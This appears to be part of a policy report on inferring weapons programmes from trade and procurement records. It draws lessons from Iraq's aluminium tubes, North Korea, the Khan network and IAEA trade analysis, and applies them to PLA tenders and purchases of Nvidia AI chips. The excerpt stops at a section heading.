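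In October 2002 most American agencies nevertheless called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had some reason to be suspicious, since inspectors after the Gulf War had found Iraq much closer to a bomb than Western intelligence had thought. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was more careful and wrote that it had no definitive intelligence of a nuclear purpose. But the dossier the British government published in September 2002 left out how much reworking the tubes would need for nuclear use, which made the nuclear explanation look stronger.

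After the invasion, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It was still unclear why Iraq had wanted better tubes, since shortly before the war it had accepted poorer ones from its own factories for the same rockets. The investigators put this down to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

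DOE's experts were right about the tubes, but they too thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The evidence they relied on was weaker than the tubes, and came partly from other dual-use purchases, such as magnets that were probably for missiles, and partly from a report of uranium purchases in Africa that later proved to rest on forged documents.

### North Korea's aluminium tubes

North Korea was trying to buy aluminium tubes at about the same time. In April 2003, after a tip to the French authorities, 214 of them were found on a French freighter at the Egyptian port of Damietta. *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (DW, 2003) identifies the exporter as the head of a German company, Optronic, and reports that prosecutors linked the tubes to North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. According to OODA Loop (2003), the tubes were British-made and were to travel through China, but the German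 authorities believed that a North Korean state company had ordered them. Prosecutors charged the exporter with breaking weapons embargoes, shipping the tubes without a government permit, and assisting North Korea's nuclear programme. The trial therefore concerned the purpose of the tubes as well as the missing permit.

The seized tubes may have been part of a much larger effort. AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005) relays a Japanese newspaper's report, attributed to former senior American officials, that North Korea obtained 150 tons of aluminium pipe from Russia and sought another 200 tons from Germany. The officials said Washington knew of this months before October 2002, when American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and, by their account, North Korea admitted it.

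Aluminium pipe has many industrial uses, so an innocent buyer could have made the same purchases. But this time the suspicion was correct. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at its Yongbyon nuclear site and told them it held 2,000.

The plant confirms that North Korea had an enrichment programme, but not that the pipe from Russia was used in it, and the German tubes never arrived. The case also doesn't show that tube orders are good evidence in general. If a country building centrifuges is five times as likely to place such an order as one that is not, an order raises the probability that a country is building them to 88% if it was 60% before, but only to 36% if it was 10%.

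The tubes also didn't show where the centrifuges would be installed or how many there would be. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, so no one could trace the purchases to a building. The visit to Yongbyon took place more than seven years after the seizure and depended on North Korea's permission.

### The Khan network and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan took Dutch and German centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1976 and built the enrichment plant that supplied its bomb. He later used his foreign suppliers to sell the technology to other countries. His associate in Dubai, B. S. A. Tahir, told Malaysian police about one early sale to Iran, which began in 1994 or 1995. The Iranians bought two containers of used centrifuge parts for about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases. Tender and bank transfer records would not have revealed the sale.

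Individual centrifuge parts can also look trivial. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes a prosecution over alloy tubes about 20 centimetres long and less than 12 millimetres wide. The tubes resembled pen blanks but were far more expensive, at about 20 German marks each. The court treated them as centrifuge components because the buyer only had to bend and finish them.

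British intelligence picked up occasional signs of Khan's offers during the 1990s and could have taken each for an isolated approach. By early 2000 it recognised an international network and suspected that Libya was a customer. In March 2002 it put together everything it knew, including Khan's move to Dubai and a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts. It also learned which banks and shipping companies the network used. Britain and the United States then waited to find out more about the other customers. In October 2003 they had the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy. DW reports that investigators seized thousands of components and that the ship's German owner had been extremely cooperative. Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December, and inspections then confirmed most of what British intelligence had concluded.

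Most of the world detected this late, but some governments had been following the signs in Libya for some time, according to Tarvainen's *Unfair Trade* (2009). The IAEA, where Tarvainen ran the unit that analyses nuclear trade, had also noticed weak indications but did not know whether they mattered. Governments that supply nuclear goods told one another when they refused an export, so that a buyer could not just try the next country, but in 2009 they still did not regularly tell the IAEA. A refused order might mean little to the country that refused it, and the IAEA, which could have compared it with other signs, might never see it.

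### What separated the hits from the misses

Iraq's tube order was extremely precise, and analysts mistook that precision for a sign of a nuclear purpose. An item suggests a nuclear purpose only if non-nuclear buyers rarely want it, and Iraq's rocket factory wanted tubes of exactly those dimensions. Analysts still need technical detail to test rival explanations. King's College London describes a suspected attempt to obtain 7075 aluminium for Iran, in which American authorities substituted 6061, an alloy unsuitable for centrifuge rotors. The two would look much the same in most trade data, because the six-digit HS code for aluminium-alloy tubes, 7608.20, covers both alloys and every diameter.

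The quantity of growth media was decisive because inspectors had a believable upper limit on innocent demand, based on the hospital use that the Security Council had obliged Iraq to declare. To make the same comparison for the Iraqi tubes, the analyst needed to know how fast Iraq made rockets, but did not have the relevant reports.

Suppliers often had information that the inspectors lacked, but the inspectors could not count on getting it. In 1994 Iraq gave UNSCOM a handwritten list of letters of credit, the bank guarantees behind its chemical weapons imports, and said that the list was complete. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, notes that the list was hard to check because it described the goods vaguely and the supplier governments were slow to help. A year later, according to the United Nations, captured documents showed that Iraq's declarations had left out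 at least $100 million of purchases by its main chemical weapons establishment. The United Nations reported that in 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraq's foreign purchases.

Access to the sites settled what the purchases were for. In Iraq the IAEA found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes, along with the ministry's files. Inspectors also learned that thousands of tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq now wanted a protective coating. Some analysts had taken the coating as another sign of centrifuges, and trade records could not have shown the real reason for it.

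Hardly any of the decisive evidence was public at the time. It consisted of sales records passed between governments, intelligence on shipments, seized goods and confidential declarations. Some of it remains secret. UNMOVIC, the UN body that succeeded UNSCOM, published a long history of Iraq's weapons purchases but deliberately left out the names of the supplier companies and countries. An outsider might have noticed unusual exports of growth media to Iraq in national trade totals for 1988, but those totals would not have shown the size of the drums or the types of media.

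### How AI chips compare

AI chips are easier to identify than aluminium tubes. A tender for H100s names a specific Nvidia product, so analysts need not argue about what it is. But Iraq's tubes show that identifying an item reveals little about its purpose. Universities and cloud companies want the same H100s as a weapons laboratory, so examining the chip more closely would not distinguish the buyers.

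Secrecy in buying chips is also weak evidence that the buyer's AI is dangerous, for the same reason it was weak evidence about the tubes. American export controls on H100s apply whatever the buyer wants them for, so a Chinese company building a shopping assistant has much the same motive to use a front company as a military laboratory does. Concealment mainly suggests that the buyer is evading those controls.

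Comparing the quantity bought with normal demand works only partly for AI chips. The number of patients limits how much growth medium a hospital can use, whereas a company can nearly always find work for more chips. Normal demand for chips also changes fast. Epoch AI's figures show the largest site's computing capacity doubling every seven months. If that continued, a site 39 times as large as today's record would merely match the record about three years from now. A purchase that looks as excessive as Iraq's growth media could therefore be just a few years ahead of normal demand. The method works better for a buyer with a narrow, declared purpose. If a hospital bought 10,000 H100s and said they were for reading X-rays, the purchase would be as hard to justify as Iraq's.

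It works better to check for the other goods a suspected programme would need. Analysts who suspected centrifuges should have expected orders for bearings and end caps. Similarly, a supposed cluster of 10,000 H100s would be doubtful without a power supply of about 10 megawatts. However, the buyer could have spread the chips over several sites or put them in a commercial data centre, where high electricity use is normal.

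Growth media spoil or get used up, so inspectors need an explanation when a stock is missing. Chips stay where they are for years, and an inspector can count them. Chip accounting, which compares chips imported with chips installed, is the closest equivalent of UNSCOM's material balance. It can show that chips are missing, but not what the installed chips are doing, and a visit might not show that either. Moving a cluster from medical research to cyberattacks requires only different software, whereas Iraq would have had to cut its tubes down to make rotors, which would have left shavings, spoiled tubes and machine tools for inspectors to find.

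The nine fermenters that Iraq took from its veterinary laboratory are a closer parallel to AI chips than the aluminium tubes are. An institution can buy chips openly for harmless work and later turn them over to a dangerous project, or rent them to one, without buying anything new. The same chip can also serve a hospital and a weapons project on the same day, whereas each tube could become part of either a rocket or a centrifuge, so analysts could at least ask which.

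## How nuclear inspectors use trade data from day to day

UNSCOM compared Iraq's purchases with its declarations under a special mandate from the Security Council. The IAEA now makes similar comparisons routinely. Its checks, called safeguards, originally focused on declared nuclear sites. From the 1990s, they focused on each state as a whole. Khan's network escaped these checks because its suppliers, workshops and customers were in several countries. In November 2004, less than a year after Libya gave up its weapons programmes, the IAEA set up a unit to bring together everything it knew about procurement networks.

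According to its head, Tarvainen, the unit assumes that a secret nuclear programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market and leaves traces when it does. Searching purchase records for AI programmes relies on the same assumption.

If a pump manufacturer refuses a suspicious order, no goods cross a border, so customs has no record of it and the enquiry is the only trace. In 2006 the IAEA began asking states and companies to tell it in confidence about such enquiries and about export licences that had been refused. It had approached about 20 states by the end of 2007, and several were supplying information. The scheme was voluntary, and a proposal to ask every member state for the same information failed in committee.

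### What states declare

IAEA analysts can check trade data against official declarations that outsiders don't have. The fullest declarations come from states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, an extension of the ordinary safeguards agreement. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) sets out what these states must report. Every quarter, they list each export of equipment or material made specially for nuclear use, with the item, quantity, date and place where the buyer intends to use it. They confirm imports of the same goods if the IAEA asks. Once a year, they also declare where and on what scale anyone on their territory carries out any of 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes.

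The IAEA can also use these reports to learn about countries that have not accepted the protocol, for example when a state that has accepted it reports selling reactor parts to one that has not.

The export list, however, dates from April 1994 and copies one drawn up by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries. The group has amended its own list many times since, but by 2023 nobody had formally proposed updating the protocol's version. The protocol's list also leaves out dual-use items, although Iraq's secret programme had relied on importing them. A state need not tell the IAEA about every lathe or pressure transducer it exports, so for these goods the analyst depends on public trade data and whatever states volunteer. *States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP)* (2015) suggests that other export licensing records would help, if states were willing to share them.

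### From records to questions

An analyst's working day, as described by Mead, in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, has four steps.

1. Collect the records. The analyst gathers the state's declarations, information from the IAEA's own aid projects, industry websites and trade databases such as Comtrade. The IAEA monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts regularly, and looks into lasers, carbon fibre and other dual-use goods case by case.

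2. Compare them. The analyst checks whether the sources agree on the type and quantity of goods, the dates and places of transactions, the names and addresses of the parties, and the descriptions of nuclear activities and sites.

3. Pick out the outliers that might matter.

4. Ask the state about them, or send inspectors.

Suppose a state declares that it exported 12 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need, but its customs statistics for the same quarter show 20. The analyst would check whether the other 8 tonnes appear in the next declaration and how much the buyer's country recorded importing. If the gap remains, the IAEA can write to the state for clarification, and it can request access to a relevant site if it thinks a visit would settle the matter. Without the declaration, the customs figure would probably have attracted no attention, because the analyst would have had no declared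 figure to compare it with.

Dual-use goods need a different method, and price sometimes helps. Export-controlled pressure transducers cost about $1,000, according to Versino and colleagues, which is more than an ordinary gauge but less than the most sophisticated instruments. An analyst can divide the value of each trade record by the number of items to get an average price. Versino and colleagues did this for two years of monthly exports to one unnamed country and kept only the records between $800 and $1,200 as worth asking about. But a record that mixes goods can hide the controlled item. If one $1,000 transducer is in the same monthly total as 99 gauges at $50 each, the average price is $59.50, far below that range.

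Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. Goodman and Stern report that cross-checks have exposed anomalies and prompted investigations, and that timelines built from trade records have sometimes contradicted other information given to the IAEA, but they name no cases. Baute and Ardhammar (2018), in *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade*, call the work effective and count about 90 trade reports for the IAEA's state evaluation groups in 2017. Both worked for the IAEA, and the number of reports does not show how many outliers turned out to be violations.

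Trade analysis can also be useful when it exposes nothing illegal. In *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (2021), Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues explain that the IAEA uses it to estimate how long a state would need to produce material for a weapon. That estimate influences how often and how intensively inspectors visit.

### The Nuclear Trade Atlas

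The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and two American national laboratories produced the *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* partly to show analysts which HS codes are worth watching. They estimated the chance that goods under a code are for nuclear use in two steps:

P(nuclear use | HS code) = P(controlled item | HS code) × P(nuclear use | controlled item).

Trade control experts estimated the first factor, which is the share of trade under the code that meets a description on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists. Nuclear experts estimated the second, which is the share of those items that goes to nuclear rather than other uses. Both groups aimed only for the right order of magnitude. The formula leaves out uncontrolled goods that end up in nuclear plants, so its result will be somewhat too low for codes that contain many of them.

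The published volume gives ranks instead of numbers for the 17 groups of goods that the selection kept.

| Nuclear relevance of the HS code | Goods |
|---|---|
| Highest | Uranium ores and concentrates; natural uranium; enriched uranium and plutonium; reactors and parts; unused fuel elements |
| High | Thorium ores and concentrates; heavy water; beryllium |
| Medium | Depleted uranium and thorium; zirconium; machinery for isotope separation |
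| Low | Radioactive elements and isotopes; irradiated fuel elements; nickel powder; tungsten articles; tantalum articles; high-purity magnesium |

Natural uranium, code 2844.10, has the highest rank. If, say, 95% of trade under the code met the control description and 95% of that was for nuclear use, the product would be about 90%. Nickel powder has a low rank because it fails at one step or both. With 1% and 10%, its product would be 0.1%. (These percentages are invented to show the calculation.)

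The volume's figures for natural uranium come from 1,149 export records. One per cent of world exports over the five years was worth $208.1 million and weighed 3,178.8 tonnes, so total exports were about $20.8 billion and 318,000 tonnes. Kazakhstan exported about 137,000 tonnes (43%) for $7.9 billion (38%), or roughly $58 a kilogram. Canada accounted for 24% of the value and 20% of the weight, or roughly $79 a kilogram. Different contracts or chemical forms of uranium could explain the difference. An analyst could check Kazakhstan's declarations against these totals and look for matching imports in China, its largest customer by value.

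A high rank means the goods are probably for nuclear use, which is usually legal, so the atlas also lists each country's non-proliferation commitments. Kazakhstan has the Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA has concluded with high confidence that all of Kazakhstan's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

The atlas also compares a product's share of a country's trade with the product's share of world trade. If beryllium were 0.2% of a country's exports but 0.01% of the world's, the ratio would be 20, which would suggest a strong beryllium industry. *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Versino, Marinova and colleagues, 2018) describes early work with the IAEA on using such ratios to judge what a state could make for itself.

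The newest edition, *Commodity and country-based views* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026), appeared in May 2026 and again shows nuclear trade by commodity and by country. It probably covers 2020 to 2024, the same period as the Joint Research Centre's *Nuclear Trade Atlas Data 2020-2024*. If so, its latest figures were more than a year old when it appeared, which is recent enough for studying a country's industry but too old for stopping a shipment.

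### Comparing both sides of a sale

Every legal sale between two countries should appear twice in official statistics, as one country's export and the other's import. Comparing the two figures is called mirror statistics analysis. If the exporting country records a shipment and the importing country does not, someone may have diverted the goods on the way or described them differently to the two customs authorities.

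Gaps between two countries' records often have innocent causes. Suppose country A reports exporting 100 instruments to country B for $100,000, while B reports importing only 70 from A for $77,000. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually do not. If these add 10%, B's figure matches A's price for 70 instruments (70 × $1,000 × 1.1), and only the quantities differ. Of the other 30 instruments, 20 may have left A in December and reached B in January, which puts them in the next year's import statistics. B may have recorded the last 10 as imports from a third country, where a distributor had stored them. In other cases, the two countries use different HS codes for the same goods, or one withholds a figure to protect a company's confidentiality.

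The Nuclear Trade Atlas is a poor place to look for such gaps because it uses BACI, a database in which a French research centre has already reconciled the two countries' reports. This gives a better estimate of how much trade took place but removes the disagreement, so an investigator who wanted to see it would have to go back to the original UN data.

For nuclear material, the IAEA uses a stricter version of the same check, called transit matching. It compares the sender's and the receiver's reports of a transfer. At first the nuclear-armed states had no duty to report their exports. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to report them in 1974, France in 1984 and China in 1991. These reports concern particular transfers of material, so mixed customs categories cause much less confusion. Neither kind of comparison will catch a sale that both sides conceal.

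### The 2021 machine-learning pilot

The C4ADS and Nuclear Threat Initiative project used shipment records that named both the sender and the receiver. C4ADS held more than 800 million such records from ten data providers. Arterburn and colleagues tested two models on these records, each for a different task.

The first model searched for shipments by companies that governments had already listed. Shipping records spell names inconsistently, so a search for "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." may miss "Big Tech Electric". The model also used addresses, cargo and trading partners. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of simple tests on the data. The analysts trained it on shipments by listed companies and treated all other shipments as unknown, not innocent. It found up to twice as many shipments by listed companies as an ordinary name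 search, about 12,000 more, and saved about 200 hours of work.

In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, this model flagged 46. Analysts reviewed them in about an hour and found two false positives. If the other 44 were correct, 96% of the flags were right, far more than for any of the invented indicators discussed earlier. But the model had an easier task, since it only had to recognise companies already under suspicion, and it did poorly at finding new ones. The analysts followed up one ship's cargo and circulated their findings within two days of its arrival, which is very fast for trade data, although the goods had already landed.

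The analysts used the second model, an autoencoder, to find new suspects, and it produced the 50 leads described earlier. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data and then rebuild them. Its training data left out companies with reported weapons links, so it learned to rebuild ordinary trade accurately. The analysts then ran it on all the shipments and looked for those it rebuilt badly.

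Specialists had to review the leads because the error measures only how unusual a shipment is, and a hospital importing its first particle accelerator would also look unusual. Later additions to the Entity List provided an outside check.

The training data are another weakness because they counted companies as ordinary if nobody had discovered their weapons work. The model may therefore have learned to treat those companies' habits as normal. Arterburn and colleagues had not yet tested the model in daily use on new data. They also warn that the records' coverage varies between countries and that governments may restrict access to the records or change what they contain.

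### What carries over to AI

Some of these techniques would work for AI chips. HS codes group AI chips with ordinary electronics, but Scher and colleagues use a price of about $31,000 for an H100, far more than most electronics cost. A shipment record with an average price per item near that figure would stand out. Name matching should also work, because the United States already has Chinese technology companies on its Entity List.

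The atlas's two-step estimate is less useful for AI chips. The second step is to judge whether a controlled item is for nuclear use, and the IAEA then relies on declarations and inspections to check that the use is peaceful. The equivalent step for AI chips would be to judge whether they are for AI, which they nearly always would be. An analyst would need a third factor, the share of AI chips that go to dangerous programmes. If AI chips made up 20% of the trade under some code and 0.5% of them went to such programmes, only 0.1% of that trade would be of concern, the same share as in the nickel powder example.

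The biggest difference for AI is that no international body receives comparable declarations of chips or training projects, although researchers have proposed some. *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation* (Stewart, 2014) sorts trade data into five categories: declarations to an international authority, records that governments keep for their own purposes, company records, findings from intelligence and law enforcement, and a programme's own requests for goods or services. For AI, the first category is missing and outsiders see only parts of the other four. The PLA's tenders fall into the last category.

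Declarations modelled on the Additional Protocol would not be enough, because the protocol's trade declarations cover goods made specially for nuclear use. AI chips are more like the lathes and pressure transducers that the protocol leaves out. A list of chips would also go out of date much faster than a list of reactor parts. A list of the leading Nvidia models of 2021 would include the A100 but not the later H100, H200 or B200.

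Outside researchers also have no right to an explanation when two countries' trade records disagree. If one country's records show 5,000 more AI chips leaving than its partner's show arriving, the cause could be smuggling, a late ship or a distributor's warehouse in a third country. If the gap were in nuclear goods, the IAEA could ask the government concerned to explain it and, in some cases, send inspectors.

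## What tenders and contract awards show about military AI

Much of what outsiders know about AI in China's armed forces comes from the PLA's published procurement notices. In 2021 CSET published a study of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, issued by PLA units and state-owned defence companies. CSET found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, with 273 suppliers. These made up about 1.9% of the public contracts awarded between April and November 2020. That implies about 18,000 contracts in total (343 ÷ 0.019), so most of the 66,000 records were probably requests or other paperwork.

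CSET also thought that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The award notices with listed prices that McFaul and colleagues collected for 2023 and 2024 total only $535.5 million, or about $268 million a year. Either the PLA keeps most of its AI spending out of public notices or the earlier estimate was too high.

### How the researchers found AI contracts

The PLA does not sort its purchases into AI and everything else, so McFaul and colleagues had to do it themselves.

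1. They took announcements of winning bids and of purchases from a single supplier without competition. They searched these for Chinese keywords, some as specific as "neural network" and others as broad as "algorithm" or "unmanned".

2. They tested each notice they found in two ways. One test looked for a second list of keywords in the project's title. In the other, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini compared the notice with a written definition of an AI-related purchase.

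3. Where the two tests agreed, they accepted the result. Where the tests disagreed, a person read the notice and decided.

4. The language model extracted the details of each award, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand.

CSET's definition of AI-related notices covers any hardware that "may" enable AI, including autonomous vehicles, and any collection or labelling of data, so a notice can count even when the buyer only wanted a drone. But the definition leaves out medical systems, which can need the same chips as other systems. In August 2025 the PLA's Air Force Medical University asked for eight Nvidia H200 chips for a medical language-model project, according to a Reuters review of tenders reported in NDTV's *Explained*. A search using CSET's definition might well miss that request.

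The awards are most useful for finding out who sells to the PLA. Of the 1,560 winners, 338 won at least two contracts, and 243 of those were companies that declared no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts worth $100.8 million. State-owned companies won contracts worth $242.9 million, and their average contract was more than four times as large. Someone who tracked only the famous defence conglomerates would see most of the large contracts but miss most of the suppliers.

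The number of awards rose 20%, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%. The PLA may have bought more AI or just published more of its purchases.

Award notices often reveal little about purpose. In November 2023 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works closely with the PLA, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". The buyer, price and date are clear, but the algorithm could be for almost anything.

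### The requests closest to dangerous capability

Requests usually contain more detail than award notices. Probasco and colleagues used the same sorting method on requests from 2023 and 2024, had the language model translate the roughly 9,000 that qualified, and then read many themselves.

Some requests describe systems that could plainly do harm. One buyer wanted a library of fake video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, along with software for swapping people's faces in videos. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Other buyers asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar or work out satellites' orbits.

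One request sought AI to test the strength of encryption methods. It apparently named MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. An army has little need for an old Japanese cipher to protect its own messages, so Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA may want to read messages it collected years ago. The choice of cipher is better evidence of purpose than a larger budget would be, though researchers also use old ciphers as standard test cases.

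Many requests are harder to interpret. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a camera or sensor detects. Probasco and colleagues often could not tell whether "algorithm" in the requests about space meant AI or the ordinary mathematics of orbits, and they included the doubtful cases. They also assumed that requests about the sea had a military purpose because the PLA had issued them, although some concerned tides, fog and water temperature. One buyer wanted a language model to look for early signs of infectious disease. Every army has reason to want this to keep its soldiers healthy, though the request might alarm someone worried about biological weapons.

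Because of these ambiguities, Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task. Their examples show that at least one buyer wanted a deepfake library, for instance, but not whether such requests make up 1% or 20% of the total.

McFaul and Bresnick looked at more recent requests, many of which name a commercial language model. A unit in Anhui wanted a practice network for computer security that had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" and offer both attack and "intelligent penetration", meaning breaking into a network. Other buyers wanted a DeepSeek model to command a group of unmanned vehicles or to work with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek model that could translate, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths.

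The Anhui request comes close to one kind of dangerous programme, an organised effort to use AI for cyberattacks. But the danger would depend mainly on how good the DeepSeek model is at breaking into networks, and the PLA did not build that model. An outsider could learn more about this ability by testing the model than by reading the tender, though the tender does show that a military unit wants to try the model for cyberattacks.

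The number of chips in a request can show whether the buyer means to train a model or only to run one. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three requests for at least eight of Nvidia's H20 chips, for a system that could run the full DeepSeek-R1. That model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H20 holds 96 gigabytes, so eight of them hold 768, enough for the model. Training such a model from scratch would take thousands of chips, so these buyers presumably wanted only to run DeepSeek's model.

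Most of the 9,000 requests had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that many were for prototypes that the PLA did not count on to succeed. The visible part of Chinese military AI is therefore mostly experiments, and the PLA presumably uses other channels to buy for large weapons programmes.

### Nvidia chips in Chinese records

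A request for a particular chip is easier to interpret than a request for an algorithm. An earlier CSET brief reported that the PLA was ordering AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen's announcement of Costello's much larger study, reports that Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 of the roughly 540 records that name a chip model, and the H100 in 58. The A800 appears in 70 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia made these two versions for China to comply with American rules.

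The totals measure how often Chinese military and related buyers sought these chips, legally or not, and not all of these requests were attempts to evade export controls. The records start in 2019, but the ban on selling A100s to China began in October 2022, and Nvidia could legally sell the A800 there for about a year after that.

A few of the records also contain clues to the buyer's purpose. In January 2024 a military cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Costello told The New York Times (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026) that the unit most likely wanted to break into protected accounts and might also train an AI system to hack. Hashcat involves no AI. It tries huge numbers of possible passwords, a task AI chips are good at. The request is therefore better evidence of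 a hacking operation than of an AI programme, and even the hacking is uncertain, since security staff also use hashcat to find weak passwords on their own systems.

Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, together with security equipment from the American companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks the purchases are consistent with a cyber range for practising attacks. That seems plausible, more because of the security equipment than the chips. Chinese rules encourage the military to use domestic technology, so the unit would have had little reason to protect its own network with American firewalls.

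In the largest contract WireScreen found, the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, paid the distributor Digital China 396 million yuan, about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 servers. Scher and colleagues price an H100 at about $31,000, so this would buy at most about 1,800 of them. By the formula given earlier, 1,800 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about six and a half days and, in less than four weeks, the 4 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek-R1 needed. The real cluster must be weaker, since some of the money went on other equipment, and it may contain older chips or relatively few AI chips. Even so, it is far larger than the sixteen H100s that the laboratory wanted.

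Some military buyers rent computing power instead. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's A100 or the older V100. That is equivalent to running about 1,140 ordinary processor cores for a year, but it does not show how many AI chips the unit would use. The PLA's logistics force has a rental agreement worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) with Paratera, a computing company. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 160 chips running for a year. No goods cross a border when a customer rents chips that are already in China, so customs data would not reveal the arrangement.

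Universities with military ties also appear in the records, usually with small orders. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026, Reuters) describes an October 2026 order by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which won the contract for "a Certain Model Algorithm". The university agreed to pay 874,700 yuan ($123,000) for two H200s, according to TradingView's *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (2026), and had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power. It won 33 of the PLA's AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, so its chips are more interesting than an ordinary university's, but two is a very small purchase for a large institution with many other uses for them.

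Similar cases keep appearing. Tom's Hardware reports that Beihang University, which does aerospace and defence research, acquired a workstation with four A100s in March 2026. In November, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported another case. The Reuters review in NDTV's article found that dozens of universities and institutes across China had bought or tried to buy H200s, so an H200 order is weak evidence that the buyer is a military laboratory.

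C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The stated purposes of its example purchases include medical AI, a "smart classroom" and the remote control of a container terminal. C4ADS is suspicious mainly because of the buyers' connections. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder with defence business. Such ties may be common among Chinese engineering universities, in which case they would barely raise the probability that a particular server has a military use. C4ADS (2026) acknowledges that its count is low, because it covers only about six months and only chips that the documents name.

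Analysts can sometimes identify a chip from the specifications in a tender, even if the buyer doesn't name it. In April 2026 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published a study by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. According to Live in the Future's summary of the study, *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200*, several universities had asked for "domestic" chips with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 matches both figures exactly, whereas Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese chip then in use, has 64 gigabytes and about 1.8 terabytes a second.

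That inference was strong in late 2025, when the universities issued the tenders, but it may weaken. Huawei has announced a chip with 144 gigabytes of memory for the end of 2026. Once universities can buy it, a Chinese chip would also meet a requirement for "at least 141 gigabytes". A tender that openly names the H200 also means something different now. According to Cheung's *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, American controls imposed meaningful constraints until January 2026. That month the United States began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case, so an ordinary university may now be ordering one legally.

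### What a request or an award proves

The same purchase can leave several records, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The buyer wanted these goods or this system | Whether anyone could supply it, and what the buyer already had |
| Award notice | A named supplier agreed to provide it, often at a stated price | Whether it arrived, and how the buyer uses it |
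| Notice of a completed purchase | The buyer received the goods | Whether the project they were for succeeded |

The two CSET collections cover the same two years and sort documents by the same method, but they contain about three times as many requests as awards. The failure rate can't be calculated from these counts, because the PLA may publish several documents for one purchase, such as a notice of intent and then an invitation to bid, and may not publish every award. The awards collection also has a gap in the first four months of 2023. But at least some requests did fail. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the PLA's cyber force, could not complete some of its purchases of American AI technology after the controls of 2022 and 2023, and had to advertise again in another form.

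Researchers and journalists often don't distinguish between these stages. Reuters wrote that Northwestern Polytechnical University "bought" its two H200s. The notice confirms neither the delivery nor the origin of the cards, and EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) describes it more carefully. C4ADS's examples of university "procurements" include a tender that had not yet led to an award. WireScreen announced that the PLA "has been acquiring" Nvidia's chips, although according to the New York Times the records end with suppliers agreeing to deliver. In a later study of Tsinghua University's suppliers, WireScreen says it reaches no conclusion about whether deliveries took place.

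It is still reasonable to believe that the PLA has received some restricted chips, though any particular order may not have been delivered. Suppliers who win public contracts usually want to be paid, and a buyer who never received anything would presumably stop ordering from them.

None of these records proves that a system works. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well any of the systems performed in tests or in use, or on whether the PLA adopted them. The buyer of the deepfake library may have received convincing forgeries in ten languages or a program that it soon abandoned. If the buyer later ordered more copies, trained staff to use the system or paid for maintenance, it probably thought the system was worth having. A request for much the same thing a year later may mean that the first attempt failed.

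### Does the Chinese military depend on Nvidia?

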